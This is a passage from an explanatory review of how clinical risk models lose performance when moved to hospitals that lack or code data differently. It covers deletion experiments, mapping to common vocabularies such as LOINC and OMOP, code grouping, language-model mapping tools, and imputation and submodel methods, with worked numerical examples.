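More complex models might adapt better to a new hospital, or they might depend more on the quirks of the old one. John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, compared the simpler logistic regression and gradient boosting with two kinds of neural network, a ResNet and a Transformer. They trained models for dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder on six OMOP databases and tested them on eleven, from North America, Europe and Asia.

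The four methods did about equally well on the databases where their models were trained, but the simpler methods ranked significantly higher on other databases. The difference came from models trained on the four smaller databases. The team found no significant difference among models trained on the two largest, where most of the outcomes occurred in thousands of patients.

So the result may be due more to small samples than to differences between hospitals. A Transformer trained on only 41 lung cancer cases at a Korean hospital reached an AUROC of 0.85 there but performed worse elsewhere. John and colleagues also used inputs poorly suited to the networks' strengths. These were age, sex, an index of other illnesses, and yes-or-no entries for diagnoses and prescriptions, with no test results and no order of events. None of the networks had been pretrained on other patient histories, as foundation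 models are.

John and colleagues list incomplete data, varying coding habits and different patients as possible reasons for poor results on new databases. They could identify the cause in one case, the dementia models, which did badly on a database of commercially insured Americans because the database covered only ages 55 to 65, while the models were meant for people up to 84.

Newer results suggest that a model's design can matter as much as the data. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested models that predict death in intensive care at 115 eICU hospitals. An early version of a graph model had a median AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.817 for gradient boosting on the same variables. A revised version reached 0.824. A hospital that had tried only the early version might have blamed its own data for the low AUROC.

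### How to isolate the effect of missing fields

To measure what a missing field costs, researchers would have to keep the patients and outcomes fixed and change only the fields. They could take a hospital that records lactate, delete it from every patient's data, fill the column as the receiving hospital's software would, and run the unchanged model again. Ideally they would do this at two hospitals that both record lactate. With invented AUROCs, the result might look like this:

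| | With lactate | Lactate deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Receiving hospital | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Moving the model and losing lactate together lowered performance by 0.12. Lactate accounts for 0.06 of this loss if its effect is measured at the development hospital, and 0.08 if measured at the receiving hospital, where predictions may depend on it more. Lactate's share of the loss is therefore either half or two thirds, and both answers are valid. If the receiving hospital has no lactate data, only the first estimate is possible.

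Refitting the model without lactate would split this loss into two parts. If the refitted model reached 0.82 at the development hospital, 0.03 of the 0.06 loss would be due to the missing lactate information, which refitting cannot recover. The other 0.03 would come from using a model whose weights assume lactate is available.

The result also depends on how researchers fill the empty column. In *Simulation study*, Bonnett, Marson and colleagues (2011) proposed adapting methods for ordinary missing data to predictors with every entry missing. More than a decade later, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a methods guide, said that how to handle missing data in external validation was still unresolved, and that most existing models come with no instructions for missing predictors.

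Comparing only patients who have every predictor changes the mix of patients. In *COMBIO* (2026), which tests risk formulas made from routine blood tests, requiring albumin and several other results left 28,988 of 434,542 admissions (6.7%). Of these patients, 6.5% died in hospital, compared with 2.4% overall.

In the same work, performance differed between hospitals even when no inputs were missing. Among patients with all the values that the mortality formula needs, the median AUROC across 112 eICU hospitals was 0.703, and the middle half of hospitals ranged from 0.674 to 0.725. Chance accounts for some of this spread, and the rest must come from differences in patients, treatment or what the recorded data mean.

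### Experiments that delete data

Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a model that predicts blood pressure, trained on MIMIC and tested on 1,060 eICU patients. One version used 22 predictors, with gaps filled in, and another used only the predictors that both databases hold. The study measured performance by R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that a model explains. A model with an R² of 0 predicts no better than guessing the average, and a model with a negative R² predicts worse.

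The model with only shared predictors had an R² of 0.214 on MIMIC and −0.115 on eICU. The full model had an R² of −0.024 on eICU and about 0.24 on MIMIC, judging by the reported drop of 110%. Leaving out the unshared predictors lowered R² by about 0.03 on MIMIC, while moving the reduced model to eICU lowered it by 0.33. According to the study, the availability of fields was not the main barrier.

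That may be right, but the eICU figures are inconsistent. The reduced model had a lower R² but also a smaller typical error, 17.3 mmHg compared with 18.7 for the full model. On the same patients, a smaller error always means a higher R², so either the two models were tested on different patients or one of the numbers is wrong. The full model also explained only about a quarter of the variation, so there was little performance to lose when predictors were missing. The result could be quite different for a sepsis model that relies on lactate.

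*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) comes closer to holding the patients fixed by comparing two models within eICU. One of them also uses observation patterns, meaning what staff measured and when. The paper measures performance by log loss, a penalty that grows as a model assigns more probability to the wrong outcome.

| Data available | Effect of observation patterns on log loss |
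|---|---|
| All observations | 0.004 lower (better) |
| Half of the observations | No clear difference |
| A quarter of the observations | 0.005 higher (worse) |
| Last 12 hours removed | 0.018 higher (worse) |

Information that improved performance on complete records reduced it when the records became sparse. Retraining on equally sparse data made the information useful again with either half or a quarter of the observations, but the retrained models did worse on complete records. However, the experiment removes some measurements across fields and does not remove a whole field.

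Removing many fields at once can reduce a model's performance surprisingly little. In *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026), the best model had an AUROC of 0.809 with all predictors, and models limited to vital signs kept much of their predictive power. Signs of breathing trouble and low oxygen were the most important predictors, so performance would presumably drop far more at a hospital that doesn't record them.

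The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, is an important predictor. In the tests at eICU hospitals, about 35% of stays had no score in the first 48 hours, which allows a natural comparison.

| Model | AUROC with a coma score | AUROC without one |
|---|---|---|
| Revised graph model | 0.852 | 0.775 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.856 | 0.768 |
| APACHE IVa | 0.788 | 0.795 |

APACHE IVa is an established intensive care score that includes its own neurological assessment, so it did not lose this information. It ranked both groups about equally well, which suggests that the patients without a coma score were not much harder to rank. If so, the missing score reduced the other two models' performance by roughly 0.08 to 0.09, over twice the average loss in the intensive care review. This estimate is rough because the two groups may differ in ways that affect some models more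 than others.

### Real gaps have reasons

The main objection to deleting data artificially is that real data are missing for a reason. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) instead adds laboratory results to an existing model. At the second of its two hospitals, 67% of all stays had laboratory results, compared with 89% of stays that ended in intensive care or death. Deleting results at random would remove them for many very ill patients, who usually have them.

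Adding laboratory results improved the ranking overall, but patients without them ranked lower. When the hospital picked the 20% of patients most likely to need admission, the new model found only 4.9% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results, compared with 22.6% for a version retrained without laboratory data. At a hospital whose feed delivers no laboratory results, a model trained with them would treat every patient as untested, as in Groenwold's simulation.

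The objection is weaker for a field that is missing for every patient, since the gap then doesn't depend on the individual patient. But a doctor who sees a lactate of 4 may give fluids and order a second test, and both remain in the record after someone deletes the lactate column. A hospital that never measures lactate would not have these traces of the deleted value, so the experiment would underestimate the loss in performance. It could also overestimate the loss if doctors at such a hospital watch other signs more closely and record them.

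Deleting a column from one hospital's data can simulate a hospital that lacks the field, but how realistic this is depends on why the field is missing. The simulation is quite realistic if doctors at the receiving hospital see lactate results and act on them, and only the interface fails to deliver the values to the model. If nobody there measures lactate, deleting the column cannot reproduce the resulting difference in care.

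## Mapping each hospital's data to a common set of fields

Some fields that seem to be missing at a receiving hospital are recorded under a different name or code, or in a different unit. Mapping recovers them by converting each hospital's data to a common set of fields before the data are entered into the model.

### One glucose test at two hospitals

Suppose a model needs blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre. Two hospitals both measure it, and a patient at one has the same level as a patient at the other.

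| Step | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Local name and result | "GLUC WB", 180 mg/dL | "B-Glucose", 10.0 mmol/L |
| Standard code (LOINC) | 2339-0, glucose by mass | 15074-8, glucose by moles |
| Unit conversion | None | 10.0 × 18 = 180 mg/dL |
| Code after conversion | 2339-0 | 2339-0 |
| Local normal range, converted | 70–99 mg/dL | 70–110 mg/dL |
| Position in OMOP | A row in the Measurement table | A row in the Measurement table |

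LOINC has separate codes for glucose by mass and by moles, so whoever converts hospital B's unit must also change the code. The conversion factor depends on the weight of the molecule, so it is 18 for glucose and about 9 for lactate.

Normal ranges still differ after conversion because each laboratory sets its own. A result of 105 is high at hospital A and normal at hospital B. This affects a model that uses the laboratory's "high" flag, but not one that uses the number itself. Whoever maps the data has to decide whether to keep the local flags or recompute them all with one limit.

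The second step, choosing the code, needs the most judgement. "GLUC" alone could mean glucose in whole blood, plasma or urine. In *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two trained graduate students in clinical medicine independently matched about 600 common laboratory tests to LOINC and agreed on only 63.4%. A senior physician settled the disagreements, most of which were about the specimen, such as serum or plasma. Diagnoses and symptoms seem somewhat easier. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two people mapped 827 terms and differed on 139.

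Mappers also have to decide which differences to ignore. For example, plasma glucose is about 11% higher than whole-blood glucose. Merging the two into one field leaves fewer missing values, but patients at a hospital that mostly tests plasma will then seem to have slightly higher glucose.

### Errors that pass the checks

A wrong mapping seldom produces an error message. If someone maps urine glucose to the code for blood glucose, the column still fills with numbers, and many of them are plausible blood glucose values.

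One defence is to check that each result's code, unit and number are consistent. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, did this for 6.34 billion laboratory results held by their employer, the data company ConcertAI. All the results already had LOINC codes, but only 73.1% had the unit expected for the code. Their program first checks whether the unit indicates a different code, for example when a glucose result coded by mass is recorded in millimoles. It then converts the unit, or fills it in if it is missing. It accepts a change only if the resulting number falls within a plausible range for that test, which for blood glucose is 40 to 400 mg/dL. Afterwards, 99.7% of results had the expected unit.

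That figure measures agreement with the program's own tables, and a result can match those tables and still be labelled wrongly. Suppose a patient in a diabetic crisis has a glucose of 45 mmol/L, or 810 mg/dL, and the result arrives without a unit under the code for glucose by mass. Since 45 lies between 40 and 400, the program would label it 45 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. If the result were correctly labelled 810 mg/dL, it would fall outside that range, so an analyst who excludes implausible results would discard it and the model would still not receive the high reading.

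Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson acknowledge that their method works less well when a test is reported in the same unit for two kinds of specimen. Mistakes are also easy to miss. In their own paper, one table gives the factor for converting grams per litre to milligrams per decilitre as 1 instead of 100, and the same glucose test appears under three different codes, one of which is the code for platelets. These may be misprints that don't occur in the working program.

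Checks on format are weaker still. Williams, Kienast and colleagues (2023), in *A Standardized Clinical Data Harmonization Pipeline for Scalable AI Application Deployment (FHIR-DHP)*, built a program that runs inside a hospital's own network and works in five stages:

1. Query the hospital's database.
2. Map the results to FHIR resources.
3. Check their format.
4. Store them in a second database.
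5. Export them in a flatter form that machine learning software can read.

They tried it on 12 tables from MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the MIMIC database. In the third stage, software could check data types and structure, but they considered it unfeasible to check meaning automatically. Two of them independently checked the meaning by hand and found slight discrepancies. They left out any item with no counterpart in FHIR's base standard. They have not shown that the pipeline works at a second hospital or that it helps a prediction model.

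### Grouping related codes

Even correct codes may not match between hospitals, because hospitals choose different codes for the same problem. *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability* (Kiser, 2022) compared two health systems in Utah and counted 87 ICD codes for urinary tract infections. Ten appeared only at the first system, five only at the second, 11 at both and 61 at neither. If a model relied on one of the ten codes used only at the first system, that input would always be zero at the second.

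Grouping replaces such codes with one broader category. Kiser grouped diagnoses with the Clinical Classifications Software, a public scheme that sorts ICD codes into a few hundred categories. Kiser also assigned laboratory tests to LOINC's groups and drug names to the top level of Medi-Span, a commercial drug vocabulary.

The study trained models on 70% of 5,775 operations at University of Utah Health and tested them on the other 30%, then on 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare, which used record software from a different vendor. The task was to detect rather than forecast four types of infection within 30 days of surgery, since the models used data from those same 30 days. Of the 9,559 detailed predictors at Utah, 44.8% did not exist at Intermountain. Grouping them produced 805 broader predictors, all of which existed at Intermountain.

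Besides the AUROC, the study reports the F1 score, 2 × P × R / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged patients who have the infection and R is the share of infected patients the model flags. The score is low if either share is low. Each cell below gives the result at Utah and then at Intermountain.

| Infection | AUROC, detailed codes | AUROC, grouped | F1, detailed codes | F1, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
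| Surgical site | 0.906 → 0.763 | 0.904 → 0.833 | 0.501 → 0.300 | 0.476 → 0.376 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 → 0.683 | 0.994 → 0.973 | 0.504 → 0.302 | 0.456 → 0.467 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 → 0.890 | 0.948 → 0.883 | 0.469 → 0.050 | 0.419 → 0.092 |
| Urinary tract | 0.898 → 0.886 | 0.936 → 0.929 | 0.153 → 0.063 | 0.244 → 0.225 |

Grouping made every drop in AUROC smaller. For surgical site infections, it halved the loss from 0.143 to 0.071. The gain for pneumonia looks very large, but Utah had only 44 cases, so each model was trained on about 31 and the test at Utah had about 13. With so few cases, a handful of codes could by chance account for much of the 0.270 loss.

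For sepsis, the grouped model lost slightly less AUROC in the move, but the detailed model ranked patients better at both hospitals. A smaller drop is therefore not always a reason to prefer a model, and a receiving hospital should compare the results at its own site. Neither sepsis model was much use as an alarm at Intermountain. Since 2.6% of patients there had sepsis, a model that flagged every patient would get an F1 score of 0.050. Both models still ranked patients well, so the problem is probably the threshold for flagging, which a hospital can adjust.

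Grouping also helped much more for some kinds of data than for others. For surgical site infections, grouping only the drugs reduced the loss of AUROC by 0.054, grouping only the diagnoses by 0.049, and grouping only the laboratory tests by 0.012. The laboratory groups were barely broader than the original codes (424 groups for 540 tests), while 94 drug groups replaced 1,311 drug names, of which Intermountain had only 531.

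### Common fields or all fields

Once several hospitals have mapped their data, someone has to choose which fields the model will use. The intersection contains only the fields that every hospital has. The union contains every field that at least one hospital has, so the model must cope with gaps. In an invented example, three hospitals join a project one after another:

| Field | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
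|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creatinine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lactate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Albumin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coma score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blood culture | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Intersection so far** | 6 fields | 4 fields | 3 fields |
| **Union so far** | 6 fields | 7 fields | 7 fields |

When hospital C joins, the model can no longer use lactate, even at the two hospitals that measure it. Hospital C has six of the seven fields, but the model can use only three of those. If each hospital independently had a 90% chance of recording each of 100 fields, three hospitals would share about 73 fields and ten would share about 35. Real gaps probably overlap more, because many hospitals lack the same specialised tests, so the number of shared fields should fall more slowly.

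If a model uses only the intersection, meaning the fields that every hospital records, there are no empty columns to fill and the model never depends on a predictor that one of the hospitals lacks. The union, which includes every field that any hospital records, keeps more information, but its gaps bring back the problems of default values and missing indicators.

Kiser also tested the intersection by training models on only the 5,275 detailed codes that both systems used.

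| Infection | Reduction in AUROC loss, shared codes only | Reduction in AUROC loss, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical site | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| Pneumonia | 0.226 | 0.250 |
| Sepsis | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Urinary tract | −0.049 (larger loss) | 0.006 |

This is one of the few direct estimates of how much performance models lose because of codes that the second hospital lacks. By this estimate, they account for about a quarter of the loss for surgical site infections and most of it for pneumonia, though the pneumonia figure again rests on very few cases. For urinary tract infections, dropping the unshared codes made the loss larger. A model can therefore transfer badly even when the second hospital has every code the model uses.

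Other projects consider how useful a field is, as well as whether hospitals record it. *Prediction across healthcare settings*, a study of emergency departments, recommends training a model at one site to find the "must-have" variables, which all sites then have to collect. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* proposes converting every site's data to OMOP and combining the top predictors found at each source site. Training at one site can miss a predictor that matters only at other sites, and combining predictors from the source sites can include one that a new hospital doesn't record.

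A third approach is to evaluate candidate predictors separately at each site before choosing the model's inputs. Researchers in four countries tried this for predicting prolonged opioid use after surgery. In an early stage of the work, reported by Naderalvojoud (2022), they defined the outcome as a new opioid prescription three to six months after the operation. They extracted 58,405 candidate predictors from OMOP tables and removed those with a frequency below 0.001. With so many candidates, a model can easily include codes that are informative at one hospital but rare or absent at another.

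The full study, published in 2024, developed its models on 41,929 patients and tested them on data from the United States, Britain, Finland and South Korea. The best model was a lasso logistic regression, which sets the weights of most predictors to zero. Its AUROC was 0.75 on local patients and averaged 0.69 elsewhere. Models did significantly better in the external tests when the researchers had selected predictors across sites rather than from the development site alone.

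Selecting predictors across sites does not correct for differences in how common the outcome is. Prolonged opioid use affected 14.6% of patients in the development data and 44.2% in the British data, so the predicted risks would probably need recalibration there whichever predictors were used. The method also needs the other hospitals' cooperation before the model is finished, and a good result at hospitals that helped choose the predictors is weaker evidence for a hospital that joins later. Grouping codes avoids this problem because a developer can do it without knowing where the model will be used.

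### What mapping loses

At hospital C, which never measures lactate, mapping produces a lactate column with the right name, code and unit but no values.

Mapping can also discard facts that the hospital did record. The openEHR standard, which is more detailed than FHIR, describes each clinical concept, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading, in a template called an archetype. In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026) mapped 198 archetypes to OMOP. Of 291 primary concept identifiers, the codes that identify what an OMOP record is about, 25 (8.59%) had no standard term. Those records get the code 0, for "no matching concept", so a program that searches by code cannot tell these concepts apart.

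Other terms had only a coarser match in OMOP's vocabulary. openEHR's version of a common heart failure scale divides class III into IIIa and IIIb, but OMOP has only class III, so both map to that value. The 8.59% excludes these cases.

Columns with several purposes are harder to notice. Of the 87 OMOP columns that the mappings fill, 35 receive more than one kind of information, and 21 of those 35 hold dates or times. For example, openEHR can distinguish when a disease began from when a doctor recognised it, but OMOP's diagnosis table has no field for the second. If one hospital puts the date of onset in the start-date column and another puts the date of recognition there, a model that uses "days since diagnosis" will run at both, but it will count from onset at the first hospital and from recognition at the second.

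The status column for diagnoses has a similar problem. It can record that a diagnosis was the reason for admission, the main diagnosis or the cause of death. One diagnosis may be all three, but the column holds a single value, so each hospital has to choose which to record. Only four of the 16 parts of openEHR's diagnosis archetype fit directly into OMOP's diagnosis table. Most of the rest, such as severity and body site, need separate records linked to the diagnosis, and Kohler and colleagues found that OMOP's tools support those links poorly.

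Two of the researchers sit on openEHR's specification board, and the comparison uses openEHR's level of detail as the standard. They acknowledge that OMOP deliberately uses flat tables to make searches across many hospitals efficient. The percentages are also based on counts of templates and columns rather than patients. A hospital could therefore lose far less or far more than 8.59% of its records, depending on how often the 25 terms without a match appear in them. Nobody has measured how much these losses reduce the accuracy of a risk model.

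### Language models as mapping assistants

Language models seem well suited to mapping because it mostly involves matching short descriptions. Wu and colleagues built a system that translates a local test name into English if necessary, retrieves the LOINC codes with the most similar descriptions and asks a language model to choose one. The system asks five times, takes the most frequent answer and checks that the code exists. They evaluated it on 317 common tests from a Chinese hospital and 288 from MIMIC's emergency department data.

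| Set-up | Share of tests mapped correctly |
|---|---|
| Full system, choosing from 1,487 common codes | 81–90% |
| Full system with its best model, choosing from all 104,054 codes | 39–41% |
| System without the retrieval step | 0–30% |

The first row is realistic only if someone has already drawn up a good short list. In the second row, some answers counted as wrong may be near-duplicates of the right code. All five models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better, but they would be given the same vague test names.

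The system did worse on the most frequent tests at the Chinese hospital (85%) than on the least frequent (93%). Potassium has separate codes for serum, plasma and whole blood, while a test for hepatitis B surface antibody is harder to confuse with others. The lower accuracy on common tests is a problem for prediction models, which rely heavily on them. A few errors were much worse than a wrong specimen type. For example, the system mistranslated the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" and chose the code for urine protein.

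*Transfer Learning for FHIR Questionnaire Terminology Binding* (2026) examined 44 cases where a smaller model's first suggestion was wrong, and found that specimens and short names also caused errors.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Right family of tests, but wrong specimen or method | 29.5% |
| Text too short to identify one code, such as "PH" | 29.5% |
| A completely different concept | 27.3% |
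| Correct code absent from the training vocabulary | 13.6% |

For the second group, a better model may not help. The missing information has to come from the laboratory.

Invented codes seem to be a minor problem when language models do the mapping. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* compared 477 code mappings by language models with those of experts and found 364 errors. Of these, 73.6% were omissions of codes that the experts had included, and 17.0% used the wrong coding system. Only five codes were malformed or did not exist. Omissions also outnumbered wrong matches in *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline*, a test on eight research projects, and human review reduced both.

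Omitting a diagnosis code is worse than omitting a laboratory code, because every patient whose diagnosis is recorded only under that code will appear not to have the condition, with no sign that data are missing. Reviewers who check only a model's proposed matches will not find omissions, so they also need a list of the local codes it left unmatched.

For now, these tools mainly save time. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* describes a tool whose first five suggestions included the right term for 92.6% of diagnoses and 93.6% of surgical procedures. The tool cut mapping time by about 75%, but people still had to map 70% of cases by hand.

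### Reuse, audit and upkeep

The best argument for mapping data to common fields is that hospitals can reuse the mapping. Testing a model at new hospitals generally takes three years or more, according to *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*. Researchers did it in days, across several countries, in a network of sites that had already converted their data to OMOP. That doesn't include the time each site had spent on the conversion, but a site does most of that work once and can then test many models.

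People can also inspect a map. A laboratory specialist who has never seen the prediction model can read the line that maps "B-Glucose" to 2339-0 and object to it. This is harder with methods that skip mapping and let a model interpret the local text. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson attach a log to every result they change, with the old values and the reason, so that anyone can trace and reverse the change. The language model tool in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) also aims to produce mappings that people can audit.

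However, mapping takes labour, much of it by scarce specialists. *Kineret* reports that when Israel's largest hospital network converted its data to OMOP, its language-based model mapped about 85% of the terms. Domain experts, including laboratory professionals and pharmacists, had to map the other 15%. The health ministry had extended the diagnosis codes, individual hospitals had added their own, and some descriptions were in Hebrew. Different teams may also map the same term differently, which reintroduces some of the variation that mapping should remove.

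The map also needs continual updating. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a hospital whose names for laboratory tests had changed over more than two decades. The researchers had to map 1,054 names to 736 codes, and 31% of the codes had two or more names. If such a hospital renames its lactate test, the new name will be missing from the map, and the model's lactate column will be empty until someone updates it. A weekly count of results whose names are not in the map would reveal the change, as long as someone is assigned to check it.

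## Predicting with only the fields a hospital has

A hospital that never measures lactate still records age, blood pressure and breathing rate, which are related to both sepsis and lactate. A model can estimate the risk of sepsis from only the fields the hospital records.

### Averaging over the absent predictor

The risk given the recorded fields equals the full model's risk averaged over the values that the absent predictor might have:

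risk(recorded) = ∫ risk(recorded, absent) × p(absent | recorded) d(absent)

The first term inside the integral is the risk the full model predicts for one possible value of the missing predictor. The second is how common that value is among patients with the same recorded values. If the missing predictor has only a few possible values, the integral becomes a sum.

Take the invented model from earlier, log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 0.5 × lactate. Suppose that 80% of patients similar to this one have a lactate of 1 and 20% have a lactate of 6. The model's risks for these values are 2.9% and 26.9%, so the averaged risk is

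0.8 × 2.9% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 7.7%

Inserting these patients' mean lactate of 2 into the model gives a risk of only 4.7%. The two estimates differ because the risk curve bends upwards in this range. Raising lactate from 2 to 6 increases the predicted risk by about 22 percentage points, while lowering it from 2 to 1 reduces the risk by less than 2. Among 1,000 such patients, a model that uses the mean would predict 47 cases of sepsis when 77 occur.

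The recorded fields matter because they change the likely values of lactate. If half of the patients with low blood pressure have a lactate of 6, the results are:

| Patients | Share with a lactate of 6 | Risk with the mean lactate | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 20% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Low blood pressure | 50% | 9.5% | 14.9% |

With an alert threshold of 10%, averaging triggers an alert for the patients with low blood pressure, but inserting the mean does not. Blood pressure helps only as an auxiliary variable, which means it improves the guess about lactate but is not a predictor in this model.

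Some models can do this averaging directly. *Predicting mortality after transcatheter aortic valve replacement using preprocedural CT* describes one for patients who receive a new heart valve. The model represents all its variables as a joint probability distribution, so it can integrate out any that are missing for a patient. Discarding every patient with a missing value would have removed 69.6% of the observations.

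Averaging assumes that the full model is right for the receiving hospital's patients and that the relation between the recorded and absent fields is the same there as at the development hospital. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) state a formal version in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*. They assume that, for some set of recorded fields, patients who match on those fields have the same distribution of outcomes and of all other fields at both sites. If the set includes every recorded field, the assumption can hold even if one hospital's patients are much older than the other's.

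If only 5% of the receiving hospital's patients with normal blood pressure had a lactate of 6, their true average risk would be 4.1%, but the model would still assign them 7.7%. A hospital without lactate data can't detect this error from its recorded predictors. It could check by measuring lactate in a few hundred patients, which is much less work than adding the test to routine care.

### Methods for a single patient

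Most methods for missing data were designed for a whole table of patients, but a program used at the bedside has to make a prediction for one patient immediately. Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues (2020), in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model*, compared three families of methods that can do this. Submodels use only the recorded predictors, marginalization averages over the missing ones as above, and imputation fills in plausible values so that the original model can run.

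Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for paper on handling missing predictor values* reports that imputation performed best overall when the methods were tested in simulations and on a large Dutch group of patients with preventively implanted defibrillators. Imputation also lets a doctor see the assumed value. For example, a doctor who reads "lactate assumed to be 2" and sees that the patient has cold, mottled skin knows not to trust the estimate.

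Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, reached a different conclusion and favoured submodels. Their comparison of what each method needs for a new patient is the basis for most of this table:

| Method | Needed at the bedside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | One number per predictor | Right only for the average patient |
| Regression imputation | An equation for each combination of gaps | Ignores the spread of likely values |
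| Multiple imputation | The original data or a saved imputation model, and computing power | Hard to run live |
| Submodels | A fitted model for each combination of fields | Some combinations have few patients or none |
| Missing indicator | A weight for "missing" | The weight depends on local testing habits |
| Trees that accept gaps | Nothing extra | The handling of gaps depends on the training data |

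The choice of method may matter less than which predictor is missing. Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) compared five methods for predicting cardiovascular disease, using a Swedish diabetes registry of 419,533 people and a Scottish one for external validation. The methods ranked patients about equally well, except when age was missing.

### Filling in one value or many

Mean imputation remains common because it is easy. *A machine learning-based risk prediction model for early preterm birth* (July 2026) used a similar method, filling gaps with medians from the training data and using the same medians for later patients. About 49% of values were missing for each of the cholesterol and other blood fat measurements, so roughly half the women were assigned the same median value for each measurement.

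Regression imputation fills in a missing value with the value expected for that patient instead of the overall mean. In the lactate example, it would insert 2 for a patient with normal blood pressure and 3.5 for one with low blood pressure. This ranks the two patients correctly, but both predicted risks are still too low, as the earlier table shows. The imputation equations can use only what is known when the prediction is made. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* describes a model for surgical patients in Utrecht. The model's imputation equations start from four facts that are always available when a procedure begins: age, sex, whether the patient will receive an inhaled anaesthetic, and whether they will go home the same day.

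Multiple imputation draws several plausible values and runs the model on each. If the draws are 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1, the average of the five risks is 7.7%, the same as the integral. The program must average the risks, not the lactates, because the average lactate is 2, which gives 4.7% again. Five draws are too few here, because there is a 33% chance that none of them is a 6. The patient's risk would then come out as 2.9%, and running the program again could give a very different number.

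A more basic difficulty is that standard multiple imputation requires a whole data set. Mercaldo and Blume explain that doing it properly for a new patient means adding the patient's record to the original data and rerunning the whole procedure, which a receiving hospital can't do if it has only the published formula. Mercaldo and Blume also tested a shortcut that imputes from the relations already fitted, but it did not perform well.

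Other researchers have had more success with saved imputation models. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues found that personalised imputation was most useful when several predictors were missing at once (*Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, 2021). For a single missing predictor, it was not always substantially better than imputing the mean. In a companion paper, Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues used an imputation model from a different group of patients (*Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, 2021). Ranking stayed about the same, but calibration got worse. One would expect this if the relation between the fields differs between hospitals, as in the example where 5% of patients had a high lactate instead of 20%.

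### A heart risk calculator without blood tests

Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, studied predictors that are missing for everyone. They used SCORE2, a European calculator for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and data on 359 women from a hospital in Bern. They hid each woman's blood pressure and two cholesterol values in turn, then estimated them from the other women's data, using age and body mass index (BMI). Two of their made-up patients show what can go wrong:

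| Method | Smoker aged 60, BMI 23 | Non-smoker aged 65, BMI 37 |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs known | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Mean of all the women inserted | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| Values expected for her age and BMI | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Average over multiple imputations | 7.7% | 4.9% |

Personalised values were worse than the plain mean for the second patient. Women of her age and weight typically have a systolic blood pressure of about 138, but hers was 110, which no method could predict from her age and weight.

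Over all 359 women, the average error was 0.55 percentage points with the means, 0.53 with averaged multiple imputations and 0.48 with the personalised values. These errors are about a quarter of the women's average risk, which was 2.1%. Mühlemann and colleagues got better results when they kept the whole range of possible risks instead of reducing it to one number. Their error score fell to about 0.35. For a single-number prediction, this score equals the average error, and for a range, it is lower when the range is well judged.

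A range can also help a doctor decide whether to obtain the missing value. In the lactate example, "a 20% chance that the risk is 27%" is a better reason to order a test than "a risk of 7.7%". This helps only if the hospital can measure lactate, even though the result doesn't reach the model. The Bern study compared each estimate with the calculator's own answer, not with whether the women later became ill, so it measures how much the missing inputs change the estimates but not how accurate the predictions are.

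### Submodels

A submodel is a model fitted without the missing predictors. With P predictors, there are 2^P possible combinations of recorded and missing fields, or 1,024 for 10 predictors and more than a million for 20. Most of these never occur in practice. A network of ten hospitals, each with its own fixed list of fields, would need at most ten submodels to handle absent fields.

Mercaldo and Blume distinguish two kinds of submodel. A pattern submodel for patients with no lactate result uses only the development patients who also had none. A complete-case submodel uses every development patient who has the remaining fields and ignores any lactate results. The difference matters when a hospital doesn't record a field at all.

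Consider 1,000 development patients with normal blood pressure, 800 with a lactate of 1 and 200 with a lactate of 6. Their doctors test all of the 200 and 300 of the others, so 500 patients have no result, and all of these have a lactate of 1. Three reasonable methods then give three different risks for a patient at a hospital without lactate:

| Method | Development patients used | Estimated risk |
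|---|---|---|
| Pattern submodel for "no lactate" | The 500 without a result | 2.9% |
| Averaging over the recorded lactates | The 500 with a result | 12.5% |
| Submodel that ignores lactate | All 1,000 | 7.7% |

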